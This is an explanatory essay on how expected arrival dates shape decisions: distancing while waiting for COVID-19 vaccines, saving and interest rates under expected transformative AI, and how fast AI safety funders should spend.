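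The case for herd immunity is even weaker if people can catch the virus twice. Iverson, Karp and Peri (2020), in *Protecting the Vulnerable during a Pandemic with Uncertain Vaccine Arrival and Reinfection*, find that policy should be stricter when reinfection is possible, and that when the expected wait for a vaccine is long, the best policy depends on the whole spread of possible arrival dates as well as the average.

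### What the wait achieved

*The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) uses a model fitted to American deaths and blood tests to estimate what would have happened without vaccines or without distancing.

| Scenario | US deaths, February 2020 to February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Distancing and vaccines, as happened | 1,180,000 |
| Distancing but no vaccines | 1,979,000 |
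| Vaccines but no distancing | 3,345,000 |

Distancing alone would have postponed infections, but nearly everyone would eventually have caught the virus while unprotected. Without distancing, vaccines would have come too late, because most infections would have happened in 2020, when the virus was also more dangerous than in 2021.

Waiting for the vaccine helped people by making their first infection much less likely to kill them. By late 2022, about 94% of Americans had caught the virus, but 68% of the population had been vaccinated before their first infection. In a rough calculation, Atkeson and Kissler assume that such an infection would have been four times as deadly without the vaccine. Herd immunity never ended the epidemic, because immunity faded and new variants got around it. In Makris and Toxvaerd's model, by contrast, people who wait for the vaccine never catch the virus.

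They estimate that the combination of distancing and vaccines saved close to 800,000 lives, compared with distancing alone. The table also implies that distancing saved over two million lives, compared with vaccines alone, but they consider this an overstatement. With no distancing, deaths in their model peak at over 60,000 a day, and people would surely have stayed at home long before then, whatever the government did. They also stress that distancing had enormous economic and social costs, which the death figures leave out. (Kissler has advised the vaccine maker Moderna.)

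While waiting for COVID-19 vaccines, people kept up their sacrifices to avoid infection for far longer than earlier research had suggested they would. A prominent 2006 study of pandemic flu had concluded that vaccines would have almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the first case anywhere in the world. The first COVID-19 vaccinations came much later than that, yet fewer than 20% of Americans had caught the virus by January 2021. Planners need to forecast how long people can keep up a sacrifice as well as when the technology will arrive.

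### How people responded to vaccine news

People may have decided how much to distance without considering when a vaccine would arrive. In Atkeson and Kissler's model, people distance more when daily deaths rise and less when deaths fall, and this rule fits the data quite well. New Yorkers reacted late to the virus despite clear warnings from Italy a few weeks earlier, and deaths in New York seemed to affect behaviour elsewhere in the country much more than deaths in Europe had. The model's good fit suggests that people responded mainly to the danger around them, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the coming vaccine.

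*Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. The researchers registered their plans in advance and surveyed a large, representative sample to test whether information about the safety, effectiveness and availability of COVID-19 vaccines changed people's willingness to follow public health advice. The information made people less willing to keep their distance, follow hygiene guidelines and stay at home, and led them to expect a quicker return to normal life.

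Makris and Toxvaerd's model implies the opposite. In it, people have more reason to be cautious when a vaccine is nearer or more effective.

One possible explanation is that good news makes the virus seem less frightening, even though the risk of catching it this week is the same. British researchers were running focus groups when Pfizer announced its results on 9 November 2020. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, one participant said the pandemic was losing its "fear factor". People may also confuse a vaccine with a treatment. If the new medicine could help someone already ill, relaxing shortly before it arrived would make sense.

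However, relaxing is sometimes reasonable. Where infections are very low, the best policy in Iverson and colleagues' model also involves less distancing if the vaccine is nearer. People who distance mainly to protect an elderly parent may reasonably plan to relax if they expect that parent to be vaccinated soon, as long as they wait until it happens.

The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they did. It also combined news about when vaccines would arrive with news about their safety and effectiveness, so it can't show how people respond to an earlier date alone. Andersson and colleagues suggest that governments may need stricter rules as the end of a pandemic feels closer, because voluntary caution will be weaker when it matters most.

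In the five British focus groups held after Pfizer's announcement, people expected others to become less careful, but nobody said they would do so themselves. The experiment is probably a better guide, because few people like to admit to breaking rules in front of a group, and participants in the experiment didn't have to say that the news had changed their mind.

Wright, Steptoe and colleagues (2021), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, surveyed British adults every month from October 2020 to March 2021, a period that covers the announcement and the first months of vaccination. Reported compliance rose among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. This looks like the growing caution in Makris and Toxvaerd's model, but Britain's severe winter wave or its new lockdown in those months could also have caused the rise.

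*The importance of sustained compliance with physical distancing during COVID-19 vaccination rollout* notes that compliance fell in the Netherlands in the year after vaccination began. Some Dutch people got vaccinated mainly to gain entry to restaurants and other venues. Because the vaccine had already arrived and many people had good reason to relax, this is weak evidence of how people behave while waiting for one.

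The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Auld and Toxvaerd, in *The Great COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout*, used location data from 112 countries and found that faster vaccination was associated with less distancing on some measures, but also with less disease. Countries that vaccinated early also tended to be richer, so it is hard to tell how much of either difference was due to the vaccine.

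It is also risky to generalise from a technology that came so quickly. The United States approved a vaccine eleven months after the pandemic began, much sooner than most experts had expected. Some had feared that COVID-19 would be like AIDS, for which decades of research had produced no vaccine. Without a vaccine, the same months of distancing would have been just as disruptive but would mostly have postponed infections.

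Atkeson and Kissler say it is unclear how people would behave even in another pandemic. They are particularly concerned about how memories of COVID-19 will affect people's willingness to distance, an effect that may last a generation or more.

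## Should people save more or less if a technological boom is expected?

If a technological boom is coming, people have a reason to save less, because most of them will be richer later whether or not they save, and each pound they save will do them less good. But they also have a reason to save more, because the boom might take away their wages, and then their savings may be all they have.

### The Ramsey rule

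Someone who spends c this year and expects their spending to grow by a fraction g next year can lend a pound at interest rate r, giving up a pound of spending now for 1 + r pounds next year. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra pound is proportional to c^(−η), where η measures how fast that value falls as spending rises. An extra pound does half as much good for someone who spends twice as much if η is 1, and about a third as much if η is 1.5.

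People go on lending until the last pound costs them as much now as it brings them later:

c^(−η) = (1 + r) × [c(1 + g)]^(−η) / (1 + δ).

Here δ is pure time preference. The c's cancel, which leaves 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. For small numbers this is close to

r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. With δ at 1% and η at 1.5, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 4%, and expected growth of 10% gives 16%. The British government uses the same formula to decide how much weight later benefits ought to get, whereas here it predicts the interest rate at which people are content with the amount they save.

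If everyone suddenly expects 10% growth while the interest rate is still 4%, they all want to save less or borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow at once, so the rate rises until enough of them would rather lend. Someone who expects the boom when nobody else does can still borrow at 4%, so by the Ramsey rule they should bring spending forward until it grows by only 2% a year.

Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because people who may not be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save. They should add the yearly risk to δ, as in Yaari's work on lifespans. A 5% yearly risk of human extinction would raise the 4% rate to 9%.

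Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore proposed, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using interest rates to find out what investors expect from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider two extreme cases, in which AI either raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. Expecting either should push up real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them but extinction would make shares worthless.

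Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate by ½η² times the variance of growth, because a bad year hurts more than a good year helps and people save as a precaution. If growth averages 10% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the predicted rate falls from 16% to 11.5%. The boom might also bring so many new things to buy that an extra pound stays just as useful, or people might care only about how rich they are compared with others. In those two cases expected growth would not change the interest rate, though a risk of extinction would still raise it.

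### When a boom is a reason to save

For a household, g is the growth of its own spending. If a translator expects to lose their work to AI and their spending to fall by 5% a year, their Ramsey rate is −6.5%. They should therefore save even if their savings lose 6% of their value every year.

A household may also save more because its wealth when the technology arrives determines how much of the new economy it will own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this incentive.

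All households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs. Each year they divide their income between spending, lending to one another, and buying capital such as machines and buildings. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives and by 30% a year afterwards. AI also takes over all human work when it arrives. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI.

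A household's share of that AI labour is proportional to

(its capital ÷ average capital)^φ,

where φ measures how strongly wealth counts. (Maresca calls this parameter λ, which already stands for the arrival rate.) If φ is 0, everyone gets an equal share. If φ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than average on the arrival date gets 10% more AI labour than an average one. If φ is 2 it gets 21% more, and if φ is 4 it gets 46% more.

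Maresca uses two sets of probabilities for the technology's arrival date. One is based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The other is based on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and gives more weight to early dates. The model works backwards from a distant year to find the best amount to save in each year before arrival.

A pound of capital earns the ordinary return, and if AI arrives next year it also gives its owner a slightly larger share of all future wages. Wages are 64% of output in the model, so the larger share is worth a great deal. A loan to another household earns interest but gives no claim on AI labour, so lenders demand a much higher interest rate than the ordinary return on capital.

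| Weight of wealth (φ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

The rule for sharing out the gains has an even larger effect on saving. With φ at 0, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich. With φ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of the economy's output. Only the sharing rule differs between the two cases, since the technology and its possible arrival dates are the same.

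No household gains a larger share from the extra saving, because they all save the same amount. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household does better by saving more, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if they agreed to save less.

Maresca accepts that a savings rate of 80% is extreme, and several assumptions push it up. In the model, every household believes the forecasts, whereas most real people probably expect life to go on much as before. The amount of AI labour is fixed, so a household that misses its share can't have more built later. Saving also has no effect on when AI arrives in the model, but if real savings pay for data centres that bring it sooner, the extra saving is not simply wasted.

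The prediction of high interest rates depends on a further assumption that only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If loans counted equally, lenders would not need extra interest to make up for losing that share, and the rush to save would push interest rates down. The argument for saving more therefore depends on fewer assumptions than the prediction that rates will rise.

Maresca's later work predicts the opposite for safe interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return on shares grows from 6 percentage points to over 20. In this version households differ, and AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may end up poorer during the boom, so they save more and accept very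 low interest.

### What bond markets show

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-protected government bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, economies tended to grow faster over the 10 to 20 years after a period of high real rates. Many of those periods overlap, so there are fewer separate cases than data points, but surveys of forecasters in 89 countries also suggested a positive link. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper also finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Several earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative link.

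In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets were not strongly confident of 30% growth in the next couple of decades. He said that even 5% annual growth would be astounding, but that it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

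How much confidence does a rate of 2.75% rule out? Andrews and Farboodi point out that a future pound may be worth nothing to its owner after either extinction or complete abundance. If q is the chance of one or the other within 30 years, and the 30-year rate would otherwise be 2%, then

1 + r = 1.02 × (1 − q)^(−1/30).

A 20% chance gives a real rate of 2.8%, close to the 2.75% Halperin saw. A 50% chance gives 4.4%, and a 90% chance gives 10.1%. The observed rate is therefore strong evidence that investors as a group were not nearly certain of such an outcome, but weak evidence that they gave it less than a 20% chance. Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, and an error of half a percentage point in that estimate changes the implied probability a lot.

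Rates have risen since then. Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) reports that the yield on 10-year American government bonds rose from about 4.3% early in the year to over 5.3% in October. This yield is the yearly return to someone who buys a bond and keeps it, and it includes expected inflation. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank who thinks investors may expect an AI boom. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

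AI companies also push up interest rates by borrowing. *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by five large technology companies. On the days these were announced, the 10-year government yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. The five companies borrowed about $160 billion in the first nine months of 2026, equal to a fifth of what the American government raised in long-term bonds. Borrowing on that scale can raise rates even if households haven't changed their plans.

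Researchers can separate AI from other causes a little better by looking at days when AI news came out. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell after the releases, by over a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors expected a boom and only the Ramsey rule determined yields, impressive new models should have raised them.

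Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier. They did not change significantly around the other 13. The result holds when any single release is left out, but it is no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios are left out.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked whether AI news could explain why estimates of the normal US real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They took the releases from Andrews and Farboodi's work, so their result is not independent confirmation. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

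Read literally, the Ramsey rule implies that good AI news made investors gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all thirty, which they consider surprisingly large. They discuss several other explanations:

- Investors who price safe bonds may expect AI to make other people rich and leave them poorer, as in Maresca's later model.
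- Gains on AI shares go mainly to wealthy households, who save much of what they gain and may put it into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue for this one, but the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases.

The effect on yields may also depend on the kind of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Daniel Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall when a company releases a model it keeps under its own control, and rise when it releases one that anybody can download and run. Bad news about AI also doesn't reliably move yields in the opposite direction to good news. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) links a fall in yields in October to fears that trouble in AI would slow growth.

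### Why rates are a weak test

In the online post where they first made their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish said that low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly wrong. Halperin leans towards the first explanation because markets are usually good at forecasting. But rates might also be low because some people expect a boom and want to spend, while others expect to lose their wages and want to save, which offsets the spending. In that case, low rates would be weak evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

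The effect of a belief on market prices also depends on how much money its holders can invest, rather than how many people hold it. A few thousand people who are sure that AI will transform the economy can't move the market for government bonds much, even if they borrow as much as banks will lend them. Many have acted on their belief in other ways. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are putting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers into building AI.

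Someone who expects extinction has a further problem, because they can't collect on a bet that pays out when everybody is dead. They can profit only if other investors come round to their view before then. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would lose 44% of its price, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But if other investors take ten years to come round, the bet may lose money every year until then, and a trader who is right about AI could go broke waiting. Rates may therefore stay low even when some well-informed people expect them to rise.

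### Should a household stop saving?

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Asked whether there was more than an even chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Elon Musk, by contrast, has said that saving for retirement will be pointless because AI will make people so rich.

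The usual reply is that people must still save in case the forecast is wrong. How much they should save depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how badly off they would be if it were.

Suppose a worker earns £40,000 a year, will retire in 20 years and will then live for another 20. For simplicity, assume that savings earn nothing after inflation, pure time preference is zero, η is 1.5, and the worker learns at retirement which of three futures has occurred. In the first, savings no longer matter, because of either extinction or abundance for all. In the second, life is ordinary and the worker also gets a state pension of £10,000 a year. In the third, AI has taken over paid work, the tax system has failed and there is no pension, so the worker lives on savings alone.

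| Savings don't matter | Ordinary future | No pension | Best amount to save each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | £15,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | £9,300 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | £11,500 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | £0 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | £5,300 |

A 50% chance that savings won't matter cuts the best amount to save by only 38%, because the worker would badly miss the money in an ordinary retirement. If there is no chance of losing the pension, they should stop saving only if they are at least 87.5% sure that savings won't matter, or 93% sure if savings earn 2.75% a year after inflation. Any real chance of losing the pension makes it worth saving something.

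If the event that makes savings pointless has a constant arrival rate, the chance that it hasn't happened after 20 years falls to the 12.5% threshold when the average wait is 9.6 years. A worker who expects a longer wait should keep saving, even though they may well never need the money.

If the chance of extinction is 50% per decade, the worker in the example has a 25% chance of reaching retirement and should save £4,200 a year. The chance would have to be about 65% per decade to justify saving nothing. Soares said "more than 50%", so his choice may fit his beliefs. Most people who worry about AI give much lower odds, and for them the same reasoning supports saving somewhat less than they otherwise would.

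Extinction would make everybody's savings useless, but a boom would do so only for people who get a share of it, so Musk's advice needs the extra assumption that savers will get one. In Maresca's first model, the boom makes savings very valuable because the rich get most of the AI. Someone who expects great abundance but doesn't know who will own it has a reason to save more, and perhaps to hold some of those savings in stocks, since in the later model the gains go to people who own risky assets.

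The worker can lose out by saving either too little or too much. If they save nothing for ten years and then learn that the future will be ordinary, they can spread their remaining wages and pension over the next thirty years and live on £20,000 a year, compared with £25,000 if they had saved from the start. If they do save from the start and the world ends after ten years, they will have lived on £25,000 a year when they could have spent £40,000.

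## When should money meant to influence the technology be spent?

Unlike a household saving for life after the technology arrives, a donor who wants to make a dangerous technology safer has to do most of their spending before it arrives. Their money can grow while they wait, but if the technology arrives before they spend it, they have missed the chance to influence the technology.

Suppose investments grow by 7% a year, and a dollar buys the same amount of useful research whenever the donor spends it. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if the chance that the technology arrives in that year is below about 7%. If the chance is the same every year, 7% corresponds to an average wait of about 15 years. A donor who expects the technology sooner than that should spend everything now, and one who expects it later should spend nothing yet.

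Hardly anyone could follow such an all-or-nothing rule, because a field has only so many good researchers to hire in a year. Suppose each doubling of a year's budget buys only 23% more research. A donor with $10 million who spends $1 million a year for ten years gets ten times as much research as $1 million buys in one year. If they invest the $10 million until it doubles and then spend all $20 million in one year, they get 2.5 times as much.

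Research also takes time. A new group that needs four years to hire staff and get results must have its money four years before the technology arrives. But a donor might keep some money back to spend quickly if a clear warning comes late.

### A model of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single fund that holds all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. The fund chooses how much to spend each year so as to maximise

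the sum, over all future years t, of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t).

Here p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor discounts later years at 2%, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first.

Q depends on two stocks that the fund builds up. Research (R) includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence (I) is the fund's control over how others develop AI, for example through personal contacts or new laws. If the fund spends x on research and y on influence in a year, Cook's best guesses give

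yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

yearly change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The powers 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces 23% more new research, or 15% more new influence. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence halves in under three years if nobody renews it. The factor c falls as more people compete for AI developers' attention. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

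The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with the first efforts, steeply with later ones, and slowly again with the last. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and this rate gradually falls towards 8.5%.

The table gives the best average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a yearly share of the fund's money.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
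|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They put actual spending on AI risk at no more than 3%. (They also quote a figure of just over 1%, but that is for all the causes supported by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money.)

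An earlier arrival calls for faster spending in every row, but the effect is strongest when the problem is hard. A hard problem starts on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a little extra work achieves almost nothing. If AGI is likely by 2030, the fund has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part, but if AGI is more likely around 2050, it can let its money grow and reach it later.

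How much the spending rate matters also varies a lot. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best plan raises the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with an even chance of AGI by 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with an even chance by 2050. A fund in the second situation could therefore spend at almost any reasonable rate.

These figures assume no warning. If the fund gets half a year's notice (a "fire alarm") and can spend 10% of its money in that time, it does 36% better. If it gets a year's notice and can spend 20%, it does 56% better. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the prospect of an alarm raised the best spending rate before the alarm, possibly because last-minute work in the model achieves more when it can build on earlier work. However, a later addition to the paper suggests that leaving out the alarm would raise the rate, so the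 direction of the effect is unclear.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits spending only about five minutes on some of them. When Cook varied nearly all of them at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These lower figures are probably a better guide than any single cell of the table, because nobody knows which cell describes the real world.

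One of the model's inputs was out of date within weeks. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the effective altruism movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his money, the total had grown by only about 50% since 2015. In the model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate stays above what funders were spending then. The collapse also showed that donors who plan to spend money later may lose it first.

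### Why a similar model gives lower rates

An earlier model, Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much lower rates. In it, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before enough research has been done, and survives otherwise.

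If AGI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. If it has an even chance of arriving by 2050, the best rate peaks at 3%. If it has an even chance of arriving within 100 years, donors do best to spend nothing for the first fifty years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the difference comes from how the models value leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's main results, money the fund still holds when AGI arrives is worth nothing. In Dickens's model, a safe arrival benefits the donors only through the money they have left, so each dollar they spend on safety makes survival more likely but less valuable. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was to spend far more of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it.

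How much a donor should spend on safety depends on how much they value survival itself compared with what their leftover money could achieve afterwards. Suppose the chance of survival is the square root of the share of their fortune that they spend on safety, so that spending a quarter gives a 50% chance. If leftover money is worthless, they should spend everything. If survival matters only because it lets them use the leftover money, they should spend a third. But if survival itself is worth at least twice what the whole fortune could achieve afterwards, they should spend everything.

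Most people would value human survival far above that, so Dickens's rates look too low for money that a donor has already set aside for safety. The rates make more sense for a donor who also cares about other causes. Dickens added the value of leftover money because, if donors can buy nothing but safety, they should obviously spend a lot on it.

Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Under that assumption, the patient donor's $20 million would buy 20 times as much research as $1 million, instead of 2.5 times, and that donor would do better than the one who spent $1 million a year. Cook and Corlouer assume diminishing returns, which make a late rush of spending less productive, so their fund has to start early. Their assumption seems more realistic, though nobody has measured the 0.3 power with any precision.

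A field can't save up people as easily as money, but it can use its current staff to train more. Cook and Corlouer made a second model of this choice, in which skills, trust and numbers grow with investment, while work aimed directly at the coming AI soon becomes outdated. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050, the best plan in the model puts no more than about 3% of the field's capacity a year into direct work at first, compared with 5–10% if there is an even chance by 2030. A field can therefore be right to spend its money quickly while most of its people are still training others.

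### What a better estimate of the date is worth

Cook later used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AGI will arrive. One forecast gave an even chance of AGI by 2027, and the other an even chance by 2039. In the medium case, if the earlier forecast is right, a funder who plans for it has a 21.3% discounted chance of success, compared with 17.8% for one who plans for the later forecast. If the later forecast is right, the chances are 17.2% with the right plan and 12.7% with the wrong one.

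Correcting the first mistake improves the result by 20%, and correcting the second by 35%. Cook's summary gives gains of 40% and 20% but assigns the larger one to funders who wrongly expected a late arrival. The detailed results support the reverse, as does Cook's statement elsewhere that people who are very confident of an early arrival have the most to gain from better forecasts. This makes sense in the model because a funder who has saved too much can start spending faster, but one who has spent too much can't get the money back.

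A funder whose confidence in one forecast moves by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing by changing plans, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes little difference. Forecasting is therefore most useful to funders who are nearly certain but might be wrong.

### How fast funders spend now

These models are about four years old or older, and the largest funder of AI safety has since increased its spending. That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that she expects it to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

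Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the couple's fortune at $20 billion. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, their foundation alone was likely to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, or 5% of that fortune. The couple also give to global health and other causes, so the grants must be a larger share of the money they intend for AI. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of Coefficient's money was meant for AI, and estimated that it spent under 3% of that portion in 2021. The same assumption gives about 10% for 2025 and 30% for 2026.

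The true rates are probably lower, because the couple have probably raised the share meant for AI and some of the largest grants cover two or three years. They would be higher if the couple have less wealth than assumed, and the same article gives Moskovitz's fortune as $10 billion. Even so, the funder's rate has risen from well below the range that Cook and Corlouer recommended to within it.

Coefficient Giving's stated policy has changed too. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which their fortune would eventually run out. The change was sudden even for Coefficient's staff. In March, Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI grants might not increase dramatically in 2026, because it might be better to build organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. In August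 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Oehlsen gives two reasons for the increase. The first is that the technology is now expected sooner. The second is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving also wants them to be large enough by then to make good use of a possible wave of new donations.

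New AI fortunes could add a very large amount to charitable giving. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Smith (2026) cites a forecast in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to giving for all causes, if donors spend 10% of their assets a year.

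By Cook and Corlouer's figures, if yearly budgets for safety research grew tenfold, an extra dollar would buy only about a fifth as much research as it does now. So donors who already have money to spend should spend it before other donors arrive, much as a household that expects to be richer has a reason to save less.

But the new money might shrink before anyone can use it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that established safety funders are heavily exposed to AI as well. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that such a loss might not matter much, because money would be worth less in that situation. If a crash meant that AI was arriving later, donors would have more time to act but much less money.

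Some of the largest funds have barely started spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation, which controls OpenAI, made about $41 million in grants in 2025. Those grants, across all causes, equaled 0.02% of what it held at the end of the year. The 2025 total is weak evidence of how fast the foundation gives now.

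Coefficient's spending is now limited more by staff than by money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and if Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. A commenter objected that five well-known safety organisations could each already use another $10 million. The reply was that some of them want to rely less on Coefficient, some of the extra work would fall below Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for its staff to review them. The models assume that funders can spend at whatever rate they choose, so they leave this problem out.

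### Which date to plan for

Donors who have decided how fast to spend their money still have to choose what to fund, and some projects help only if AI arrives early, while others help only if it arrives late. The value of preparing for a particular arrival date is the probability that AI arrives then, multiplied by how much difference the work would make if it did.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives in three years and a 70% chance that it arrives in twelve. A donor can pay for a quick project that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI arrives early, or for a slow one that would cut it by 1 point if AI arrives late. The quick project cuts the risk by 0.6 points on average (0.3 × 2) and the slow one by 0.7 (0.7 × 1). The slow project is slightly better, even though the donor has twice as much influence if AI arrives early. The quick project would be better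 if it cut the risk by more than about 2.3 points when AI arrives early.

Some people argue that money can influence an early arrival enough to outweigh its lower probability. If AI arrives within a few years, governments and most other funders will have done little to prepare, so each project counts for more. The danger is also likely to be greater, so there is more of it to remove. A reply to Ord's *Broad timelines*, an essay on planning with an uncertain date, adds that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. It also argues that work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

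Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early arrival is more dangerous and more neglected, but points out that a later date gives donors and researchers more time to build up resources. It compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. Results would improve by less than that, because returns diminish and other people would already have dealt with some of the danger.

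Forethought makes the less familiar point that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two contributors separately estimated how good that future would be if the technology arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They rated it 29% and 54% better for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also rated it 93% and 58% better for 2035 than for 2045, largely because they expect China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

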